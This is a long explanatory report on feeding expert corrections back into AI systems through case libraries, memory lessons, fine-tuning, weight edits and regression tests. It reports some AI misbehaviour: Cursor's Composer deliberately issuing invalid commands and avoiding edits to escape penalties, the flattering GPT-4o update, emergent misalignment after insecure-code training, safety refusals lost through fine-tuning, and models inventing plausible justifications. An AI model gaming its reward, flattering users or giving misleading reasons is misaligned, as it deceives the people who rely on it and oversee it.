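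A small library is also less accurate. CaseLaw's F1 score, averaged over the risk levels, was 64.0% with 1,000 cases and 83.8% with 40,000. The mix of cases also matters. F1 fell to 69.3% when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5% when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. If the pharmacist adds every take-back question the forum receives, dozens of almost identical cases could outvote the one disguised offer that most resembles a new post. A few varied examples would probably be more useful.

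CaseLaw can also add its own logged decisions to its library. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch may be added if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. This takes much less work than labeling every case, but one in every 20 added cases could be a wrong precedent.

### Lessons that the model reads

A vote can decide between "remove" and "leave up", but it can't provide the steps an agent needs for a task like a bank transfer. For such tasks, the system needs to store advice that a language model can read and apply. This kind of correction memory is like Mitchell's notebook in a student's back pocket.

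In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory system sold by their employer, The Memory Company, on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. An attempt succeeded only if it left the bank's database in exactly the right state.

The agent attempted each task four times and received feedback after each attempt. In one condition the feedback was only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also included the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a lesson in the form "WHEN the customer does this, THEN take this action", and could search for it in later conversations. If the feedback showed only that it had failed, the agent could record what to avoid but was not allowed to guess the right action. After a correction, software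 rejected any lesson that left out essential details, such as an amount or a product name.

The table gives the results for Mistral Large, a model that organizations can run on their own computers. The last column shows how often one success was followed by another on the next attempt.

| Feedback stored in memory | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Success repeated at next attempt |
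|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 61% |
| Pass-or-fail verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |

Verdicts raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. With corrections, the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. Each model also improved when given lessons that the other had written, so stored lessons may remain useful after an operator replaces the base model.

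Corrections helped the agent solve many more tasks, but it repeated those successes less reliably than the ones it achieved with verdicts. This is probably because verdicts mostly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve, while corrections helped it solve harder tasks, but only on some attempts. The estimate for verdicts is based on only 16 tasks, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 23 points.

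Even being given the full solution often failed to help the agent. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of these at least once but failed the other 62 on all four attempts, even though it received the full solution after the first. An expert who supplies the right answer therefore cannot assume that the agent will store it usefully, retrieve it and carry it out.

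The lessons also seem to have helped only when the agent repeated the same task. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so by the later first attempts the memory already held dozens of lessons from other tasks. Yet success on first attempts was about the same as without memory, perhaps because each task depended on a different bank rule. The researchers ran each condition only once, and their feedback was always correct, whereas a busy bank employee would sometimes give wrong feedback or none.

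### When a lesson reaches the wrong case

A correct lesson can still do damage if the system applies it too widely. In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, the assistant derived programs from simulated corrections, and one of them did damage in this way. The programs helped overall, and when the researchers drew corrections from only half of the clinical trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

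However, the gains were uneven. Of the 31 types of question, ten improved by more than one percentage point and twenty hardly changed. F1 for questions about dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%. For 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block a protein that helps tumors grow blood vessels, it fell from 100% to 5.9% because the assistant reused a program it had learned for a related type of question.

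Those 17 questions were 1.4% of the test, so the collapse in accuracy on them lowered the overall score by only about 1.3 points, and larger gains elsewhere hid it. The system had checked every program before storing it. Most programs had to reproduce at least 90% of the corrected values, including some withheld from the model when there were enough. But this check only tested whether a program worked for the questions it came from, not whether the assistant would apply it to other questions. Expert review might not have caught the problem either, because an expert who saw only the program and its good test results could easily have approved it.

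*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes the same problem in lessons that agents write in ordinary language. The lessons often helped with similar tasks but caused errors in tasks just outside their proper scope, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Some harmful lessons contained a valid rule, and narrowing its scope could reduce the harm while keeping the benefit. For the pharmacist, "Leave up posts about leftover medicines" would be too broad, because it would also protect sellers' posts.

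TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues' correction system for coding agents, stores such limits explicitly. It records each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and keeps the user's own words as evidence. It removes a rule only when the user explicitly takes it back.

### Old and new versions side by side

A store can become less reliable as it grows, even if every entry was correct when added. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and found that accuracy generally declined. It distinguishes four causes: summaries may drop details, similar entries may crowd out the right one, the agent may use an old version of something that has changed, or maintenance may remove knowledge, for example when an operator replaces the model that manages the memory. An expert sees the same wrong answer in each case, but each cause needs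 a different repair.

Outdated entries are a particular risk after a policy change. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this risk with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. The store contained both old and new statements, and the software had to find the current one. Ordinary embedding search ranked an outdated statement first on 53% of 468 test questions. This is to be expected, because old and new statements about the same athlete match the question about equally well.

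Sorting the two closest results by date put the current statement first 92.5% of the time. But the old statement usually remained among the top five, where the model writing the answer could still read it, and one of the two models tested answered less accurately after the sorting. Another comparison used two versions of the store, one that had overwritten old statements and one that had kept them. Both versions returned the same statement first for every question, but when the statements carried no dates, the models' accuracy was 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points higher with the version that had overwritten the old ones. An organization that checks only whether the right entry comes first would miss this difference.

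Overwriting old entries works only if the software can match entries about the same thing. When every statement used the person's full name, a simple name-matching method put the current fact first 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, this fell to 16.9%. A method that allowed inexact matches reached 71.4%. Two versions of a moderation principle may share no name, so matching them is probably harder. Having the pharmacist link each new correction to the one it replaces would be safer than relying on the software to find the old one.

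Removing the replaced entry also avoids depending on the model's judgment. *STALE* (2026) used 400 scenarios in which new information made an old memory invalid, and found that a model could recognize that the memory was out of date and still fail to act on the update. Models were also easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true. The hardest scenarios were those in which one change invalidated several other memories too. If the pharmacies ended their take-back scheme, for example, the forum would have to correct its advice on where to return tablets and every stored reply that depended on that advice.

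### What summarizing and rewriting lose

Many memory systems save space by having a language model summarize older entries. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about one thirty-seventh of their original length. The model could then answer only 40% of questions about the facts. For the other 60%, it replied that it did not have the information, so a user would at least have known that something was missing.

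The loss of instructions was harder to notice. The researchers placed 20 unusual requirements in a long conversation about a software project, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three. Of these, 91% survived one round of summarizing, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model kept working confidently and broke the requirements it had lost. Expert corrections are especially vulnerable to this because experts write them where the model's usual behavior is wrong, and the model returns to that behavior if a summary drops the correction.

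A small store may not need summarizing. In the same experiments, the model retrieved facts perfectly from a prompt containing 7,000 of them. But these facts were short and clearly labeled, and the model had to look them up rather than apply them as rules.

Many systems also rewrite their lessons whenever new experience arrives. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 on 33 visual puzzles that it could solve at least sometimes without memory. Without memory, it solved them in 58.5% of attempts. They then had the model write lessons from correct solutions to these puzzles and update those lessons repeatedly. After ten rounds, its success rate on the same puzzles had fallen to 38.5%.

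To find out which part of the process did the damage, they restricted what the model could do when it updated the memory.

| How the memory changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Model added lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Model added and deleted lessons but did not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Model added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
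| System kept the original cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The rewritten lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied, mixed up different kinds of problem, or fitted only the examples the model had already seen. All seven memory systems the researchers tested became less useful after an early peak in at least one setting. The decline also occurred with stronger models. When GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, accuracy rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%.

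In these experiments, models wrote the lessons themselves, mostly about puzzles, games and online shopping. An expert who writes and checks each lesson may avoid some of the errors. But if software later merges the pharmacist's lessons into shorter ones, it can drop an exception in the same way. The forum should therefore keep the original posts and the pharmacist's own words, and not let anyone overwrite them with a summary.

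Deleting a bad lesson may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) points out that an agent acts on a faulty lesson while it is in the store, and that the system saves records of those actions. If the system later draws new lessons from those records, the error can return after the original lesson is deleted. The paper reports patterns consistent with this but does not show that it always happens. On the forum, a bad lesson about leftover medicines could lead to wrong decisions that enter the case library as precedents. When the pharmacist deletes the lesson, someone should also review the decisions the model made while the lesson was active.

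Wang and colleagues instead store only records of past tasks and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves similar records. If past results suggest that guidance helps, the model writes guidance for that task, which the system discards afterwards. Across three sets of tasks and three models, agents using this method succeeded in an average of 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that retrieved the stored records directly and 49.0% for agents that retrieved stored lessons. Temporary guidance can still be wrong, but it directly affects only one task, and correcting the underlying records can change the guidance for the next one.

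## Periodic fine-tuning and direct editing of weights

Fine-tuning builds corrections into the model's weights, so the system no longer has to look them up or apply them separately for each new case. The forum's model could then recognize a disguised offer of painkillers without a longer prompt or a search. It might also recognize disguises that nobody has described. But experts can no longer see where a correction is stored, and training can alter behavior that nobody meant to change.

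### How a correction becomes training data

Engineers can train the model on the pharmacist's corrections in three forms. A label pairs a post with the right decision, and supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce that decision. A preference records which of two answers an expert liked better. Preferences suit drafted replies, which have no single right version. A reward is a score for an answer the model itself produced. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

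The choice affects how many expert judgments an organization needs. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes labeling at Meta. Policy specialists label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend about two months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred reliable labels to a few thousand takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

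In tests on three moderation tasks built from Meta's production data, a model trained by reinforcement learning on a few hundred expert labels often matched or beat one fine-tuned on tens of thousands. One task used 661 labels for reinforcement learning and another used 200.

For each post, the model writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning and a decision. The software compares each answer's reward R with the average for the group:

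advantage = (R − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the forum's model judges a post eight times, and one label is used to score every attempt. Six answers are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training mildly reinforces the reasoning that led to the right answers and strongly discourages the reasoning that led to the wrong ones. If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the post.

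Liu and colleagues therefore also tried training only on examples where the model gave different answers across attempts. Training on 61 such examples gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set of 677. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper's subsets add up to 703 examples, not 677. The method also discards cases that the model gets wrong every time, which may be the ones an expert most wants to fix.

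Using fewer labels took more computation and careful tuning. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 18% to 85% when the researchers increased the number of samples processed before each weight update from 128 to 2,048. When they mainly rewarded correct decisions, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, because it could get the reward without them. They added rewards for a suitable length and for reasoning that met a written rubric, and one model's F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Experts can influence training by writing such rubrics as well as by labeling. The paper reports no live rollout, so it doesn't show how the models would handle a policy that keeps changing.

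### From collection to release

Experts have much more influence at the start and end of a periodic fine-tune than in the middle.

| Step | What happens | What the expert can control |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Experts label, compare or correct outputs | The judgments and the stated reasons |
| Filtering | Software and reviewers discard contradictory or outdated examples | Which old labels still fit the policy, if anyone asks |
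| Training | Engineers choose the method, the settings and the mix of old and new examples | Usually nothing directly |
| Testing | The new version answers cases kept out of training | The test cases and what counts as a serious failure |
| Release | The operator moves a few users to the new version, then the rest | A veto, if the organization grants one |

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cycle at Airbnb, where a model drafts replies for customer-support staff. Forty staff members annotated more than 5,000 cases while serving customers, about 11 a day each. They chose the better of two drafts, recorded whether they used it and why, marked which retrieved documents were relevant, and named documents the system had missed. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the entries about missed documents when staff made them during the conversation, and with 63.9% when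 staff made them afterwards.

Reviewers and a language model then looked for contradictions, such as a staff member who preferred one draft but sent the other. The automatic filter removed 34.5% of the examples intended for the model that writes replies. Updates now take weeks instead of the three months they took under Airbnb's earlier process, in which annotators worked through old conversations separately.

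| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the old kind of annotations | Fine-tuned on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources staff cited (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Fine-tuning on the old kind of annotations produced roughly half of the improvement, and the new way of collecting annotations produced the rest. Staff also adopted the new model's drafts 4.5% more often. The pilot was short. Models scored the replies for helpfulness, but people who compared the replies preferred the fine-tuned model's in 60% of cases and the old model's in 33%.

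In a separate comparison, training on preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only preferred drafts that staff had used, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Staff apparently liked some drafts that they would not send to a customer.

Without deliberate annotation, an organization may collect very little to train on. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's internal assistant for more than 30,000 employees received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. One kind of error was sending a question to the wrong specialized component, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. A language model flagged 140 such errors, but only 32 were real.

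The team added those 32 corrections to 729 other examples and fine-tuned a model about a tenth the size of the old one. The new model was cheaper to run and cut the time per decision from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, while accuracy stayed at 96%. That accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned the corrections. If the team split the examples at random, only about 13 of the roughly 274 test questions were corrected ones, so a model could have gotten all of them wrong and still scored 95%.

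### Adapters

NVIDIA trained its model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only those.

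Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. The forum could also train one adapter for medicines and another for insults, and withdraw the first without losing the second. But corrections blend together inside an adapter as they do in ordinary weights, so the pharmacist cannot remove just one of them. Some operators also merge the adapter into the main weights, as Airbnb did to make its model run more efficiently. An engineer then needs a saved copy of the earlier version to undo the change. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on.

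### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains on its users' behavior without asking them for corrections. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, which Cursor published in September 2025, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

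0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Someone who wanted fewer interruptions could raise that threshold by changing the two numbers. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

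Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after testing it for serious regressions. In a live comparison, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

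The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. In a system like this, domain experts would have the most influence by helping to define the reward and by watching for behavior that earns it without doing the task well.

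### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behavior to a combination of changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations, and the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning.

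Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers, but it did not measure how much they contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said more generally that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

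Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They had not been asked to check for sycophancy, though, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy either. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

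The trial with users was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped shape the model. If flattery earned good ratings in training, it would probably earn them in the trial too. The testers' judgment was more independent, but they had no numbers to weigh against the favorable ones.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for users to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when testers' impressions are the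 only evidence.

### Forgetting earlier skills

Fine-tuning on new examples can erase older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forgot much less when they learned a task by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning. The further a model's answers on the new task moved from the original model's, the more it forgot. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference and attributed it to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own outputs. By this account, training a model to copy an expert's answers can change its behavior more than rewarding the best of its own attempts.

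Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute that explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026). They repeated some of the earlier experiments with smaller batches and a lower learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When a model learned to use software tools with these settings, it scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than with the original settings but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. Engineers who choose settings only by the score on the new task can therefore lose a lot of the model's older abilities for a tiny gain on the new one.

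The method still mattered for one of their tasks, legal questions from the US bar exam. When the researchers allowed at most three points of forgetting, supervised fine-tuning improved the score by 7.3 points. Self-distillation, which trains on the model's own answers with an expert's answer as a guide, improved it by 18.5. The disagreement is not settled, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also compared dozens of settings, on a smaller model, and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning.

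Engineers have to test a model's older abilities before they choose a version, whichever method they use. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of lost abilities in the training statistics they tracked. Performance fell most when models had to write code, solve mathematical problems, follow instructions or respond to harmful requests, and much less on multiple-choice questions. Three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine, so a small team could manage the testing.

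Including older examples in each round of training also helps. When Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture of old and new annotations at Airbnb, the share of relevant documents among the top eight was 8% higher on older cases and 4% higher on recent ones than when they used only new annotations. After a policy change, however, someone has to relabel the old examples before mixing them in, or the model will learn both policies.

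### Side effects outside the subject

Harmless training data can also make a model answer requests that it used to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused almost all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on only 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a comparable test, so a specialist who checked only answers in their own subject could easily miss the loss of safety.

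The model could still recognize a harmful request. The researchers found that its internal signals still contained a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it in the last layers. This fits their finding that a few safety examples could restore refusals. LoRA reduced the damage when there was little training data but helped less when there was more. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics still weakened refusals substantially, while a method that protects the relevant internal signals preserved them much better. *DataShield* (2026) proposes removing the training examples most likely to weaken refusals, using a few safety examples as a reference.

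These risks depend on what the model is used for. A classifier that can answer only "remove" or "leave up" has few ways to give dangerous advice. If the forum fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about leftover medicines, it should include safety examples in the training data and test the chatbot on requests unrelated to returns.

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior well beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect disappeared when users in the training data explained in their requests that the flawed code was for a security class. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by researchers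 at OpenAI, found that further training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the change.

An organization that collects corrections also collects many bad answers. If a mistake in the data process trains the model to imitate those answers, the model may get worse on other subjects too.

### Changing a single fact in the weights

Direct weight editing tries to avoid side effects by changing one fact without a general training run. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To find where a model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, they scrambled the model's internal representation of the tower's name, so that it no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original signals one place at a time and recorded which ones brought the answer back.

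The signals that mattered most were in the middle layers. ROME treats a table of weights there as a store that links subjects to facts, and calculates a small change to it that links the Eiffel Tower to a new city, such as Rome. The researchers then tested whether the model gave the new answer to reworded questions and still placed other Paris landmarks in Paris. A successor, MEMIT, spread the changes over several layers and could insert thousands of facts at once.

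Later studies found that successive edits damage the model. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) observed that models slowly lost earlier edits and general abilities, then abruptly collapsed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that even single edits worked only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests had given the model parts of the correct answer while it was responding. The methods Yang and colleagues tested failed badly after 1,000 successive edits.

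An organization that made edits as fast as pathologists at the busiest ripple-down laboratory added rules would reach 1,000 edits in less than two months. Editing also suits only some corrections, such as "The prime minister is now Rishi Sunak," which links a subject to a fact. The pharmacist's principle describes how to judge an unlimited variety of posts, so there is no single association to replace.

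### When to move a proven correction into the weights

A correction can begin as a rule or an instruction and move into the weights later. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a system designed for this at Adobe. After each support conversation, a model proposes changes to its own instructions. The system tries each change and keeps it only if the average user rating rises by at least 0.05 stars on a five-star scale and the rise is statistically significant. If the change fails, the system tries to repair it once and then restores the earlier instructions.

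When the accepted changes exceed a set length, the design calls for fine-tuning the model on examples produced under the new instructions, which frees space in the prompt for more. Five-star examples get full weight, three-star examples get half, and one-star examples get none. Costa reports handling four to five times as many support tickets per hour with the system, but the study covers only Costa's own work. The design also relies on ratings, so it carries the risk that OpenAI encountered. An instruction that makes the model more flattering could pass the test and end up in the weights.

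Fine-tuning best suits corrections that apply to most cases, have stayed the same for a long time and come with many varied examples, such as a company's programming conventions. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports a live comparison at Google in which a Gemini model fine-tuned for the company's engineers needed 23.14% fewer iterations per turn than the ordinary version. The principle about leftover medicines might qualify after a year of steady use, but a ban on one newly advertised product should probably stay in a rule that the pharmacist can switch off. A model fine-tuned on the ban might keep applying it after it is lifted, as the model in Lu and colleagues' moderation experiment appears to have done with an old policy.

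Moving a correction into the weights makes it harder to inspect. An expert can read a sentence in a policy, see its exceptions and ask a colleague whether it is still right, but nobody can locate the same correction among billions of weights. The model's own explanation is a poor substitute. In Meta's experiments, models that went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning increasingly justified the expected decision with plausible reasons that did not follow from the policy or the post.

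This gives the forum another reason to keep the pharmacist's original wording and cases. Before removing the instruction from the prompt, an engineer can test the new model without it on those cases, including near misses such as offers that mention a pharmacy. If the model handles them correctly, the engineer can shorten the prompt. If the policy changes later, the pharmacist can revise the saved wording and relabel the cases, and the engineer can use both to train the model again.

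## Testing whether a revision breaks something else

A revision can fix the cases that prompted it and break others, as the exemption for the word "leftover" did when it let 15 real offers through. The people who write a revision usually haven't thought of the cases it will break, so they need to compare the old and new versions on every case in a golden set.

### Why a better average can hide new errors

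Suppose the forum tests a revised model on 1,000 labeled posts. The old version judged 900 correctly and the new one 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The table compares the two versions post by post.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The revision fixed 50 posts and broke 30. Accuracy reflects only the difference, and it would have risen just as much if the revision had fixed 20 posts and broken none. The 30 broken posts are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced a measure of them for image classifiers:

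negative flip rate = cases that went from right to wrong / all test cases

Here the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%. Some papers use the same name for a different calculation. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old version got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips. In the example, that share is 30/80, so the old version would have avoided more than a third of the new one's mistakes.

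Flips occur even when nobody intends to change the model's behavior. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the images. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to language, where retraining a text classifier with a different random start gave negative flip rates of about 2% to 4% on most tasks. According to *MUSCLE* (2024), negative flips are more common when the new model is only slightly better overall.

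A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked two versions of a small Llama model each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. The newer version was 1.6 percentage points more accurate overall. It did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and in physics it got worse on more questions than it improved on. When Cacioli compared only one answer per question from each version, performance appeared to have changed on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over the ten attempts. This comparison also missed 179 reliable changes.

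An organization should therefore run each test case several times, or at least the cases whose results flip. It also has to decide how much variation to tolerate, which *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) lists as an open research question. If the model used to judge a post correctly nine times in ten and now does so seven times in ten, the pharmacist might accept the drop if the post is a rude joke but not if it offers opioids.

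Some revisions change a system's scores without changing its decisions. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) added an irrelevant entry to the shared rules of an agent that rates how well job openings suit a candidate. The average rating rose by 0.17 on a five-point scale, but no recommendation changed. They tested only 12 job descriptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if a system's scores determine a ranking or a queue, its operator should compare the scores as well as the decisions.

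### Whether the improvement is real

With 50 fixes and 30 breaks, the revision might have come out ahead by luck. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, checks this using only the 80 posts that one version got right and the other got wrong. If the revision made no real difference to accuracy, each of these posts would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would then occur only about 3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

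Someone who treated 90% and 92% as results from separate sets of posts would get a probability of about 12% and might conclude that the improvement was luck. The paired test is more sensitive because the difficulty of the posts is the same for both versions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many cases as an unpaired one.

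Let f be the share of cases the revision fixes and b the share it breaks. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many cases:

N = 7.85 × (f + b − (f − b)²) / (f − b)²

For the forum's revision, f is 0.05 and b is 0.03, so N is about 1,560. The forum was somewhat lucky to detect the improvement with 1,000 posts. An unpaired test would have needed about 3,200 posts.

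Even a clear result shows only that the fixes outnumber the breaks. If the 50 fixed posts are jokes about aspirin and the 30 broken ones include offers of opioids, the pharmacist may reject the revision anyway. Someone with the pharmacist's knowledge therefore has to read the broken posts, which takes only a few minutes for 30 posts.

### Rare and serious errors

Suppose the new version makes no mistakes of a certain kind in n test cases. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

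p = 3/n

This is the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and advised using it when there are more than 30 cases.

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
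|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests. No failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but it hardly helps to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

The forum's test needs enough relevant posts. A random sample of 300 posts about medicines would contain about 30 offers. Even if the new version caught all 30, it might still miss nearly 10% of offers. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the forum would need about 300 offers, which would mean labeling about 3,000 random posts. It makes more sense to collect offers deliberately from past removals and the pharmacist's own examples. Small groups also need their own scores. In the test of the clinicians' assistant, the learned program that cut F1 from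 100% to 5.9% on one type of question hardly affected the overall result.

Failures also tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models thousands of variants of the same school mathematics problems. On one problem about colored balls, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers tested the failure-prone variants more often and corrected for this in the calculation, so they could estimate a failure rate with up to 156 times fewer attempts than random sampling.

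Software can easily vary the numbers in a mathematics problem, but the forum would need the pharmacist to suggest what kinds of posts the model might often get wrong, such as those with slang names for drugs or questions that turn into offers. Since hard cases make the model look worse than it is on ordinary posts, the forum should report results on them separately from results on a random sample.

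### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform tests its human moderators and its models with a golden set. The paper's example is Pinterest's policy on adult content.

1. **Experts label the cases.** Specialists in the policy decide the right label for each item and settle disagreements. The set contains similar numbers of violating and harmless items. Pinterest links each label to a version of the policy and never alters a published version of the set.
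2. **Software looks for gaps.** It sorts images into 256 visual groups and measures how many of these groups the set covers. A small model then estimates, from each new item's embedding, how likely such an item is to be in the set already. The experts label the least likely ones first.
3. **Experts relabel the set when the policy changes.** The items whose labels change form the policy delta. The policy team can see from them what the new wording would do before anyone applies it to users' posts.
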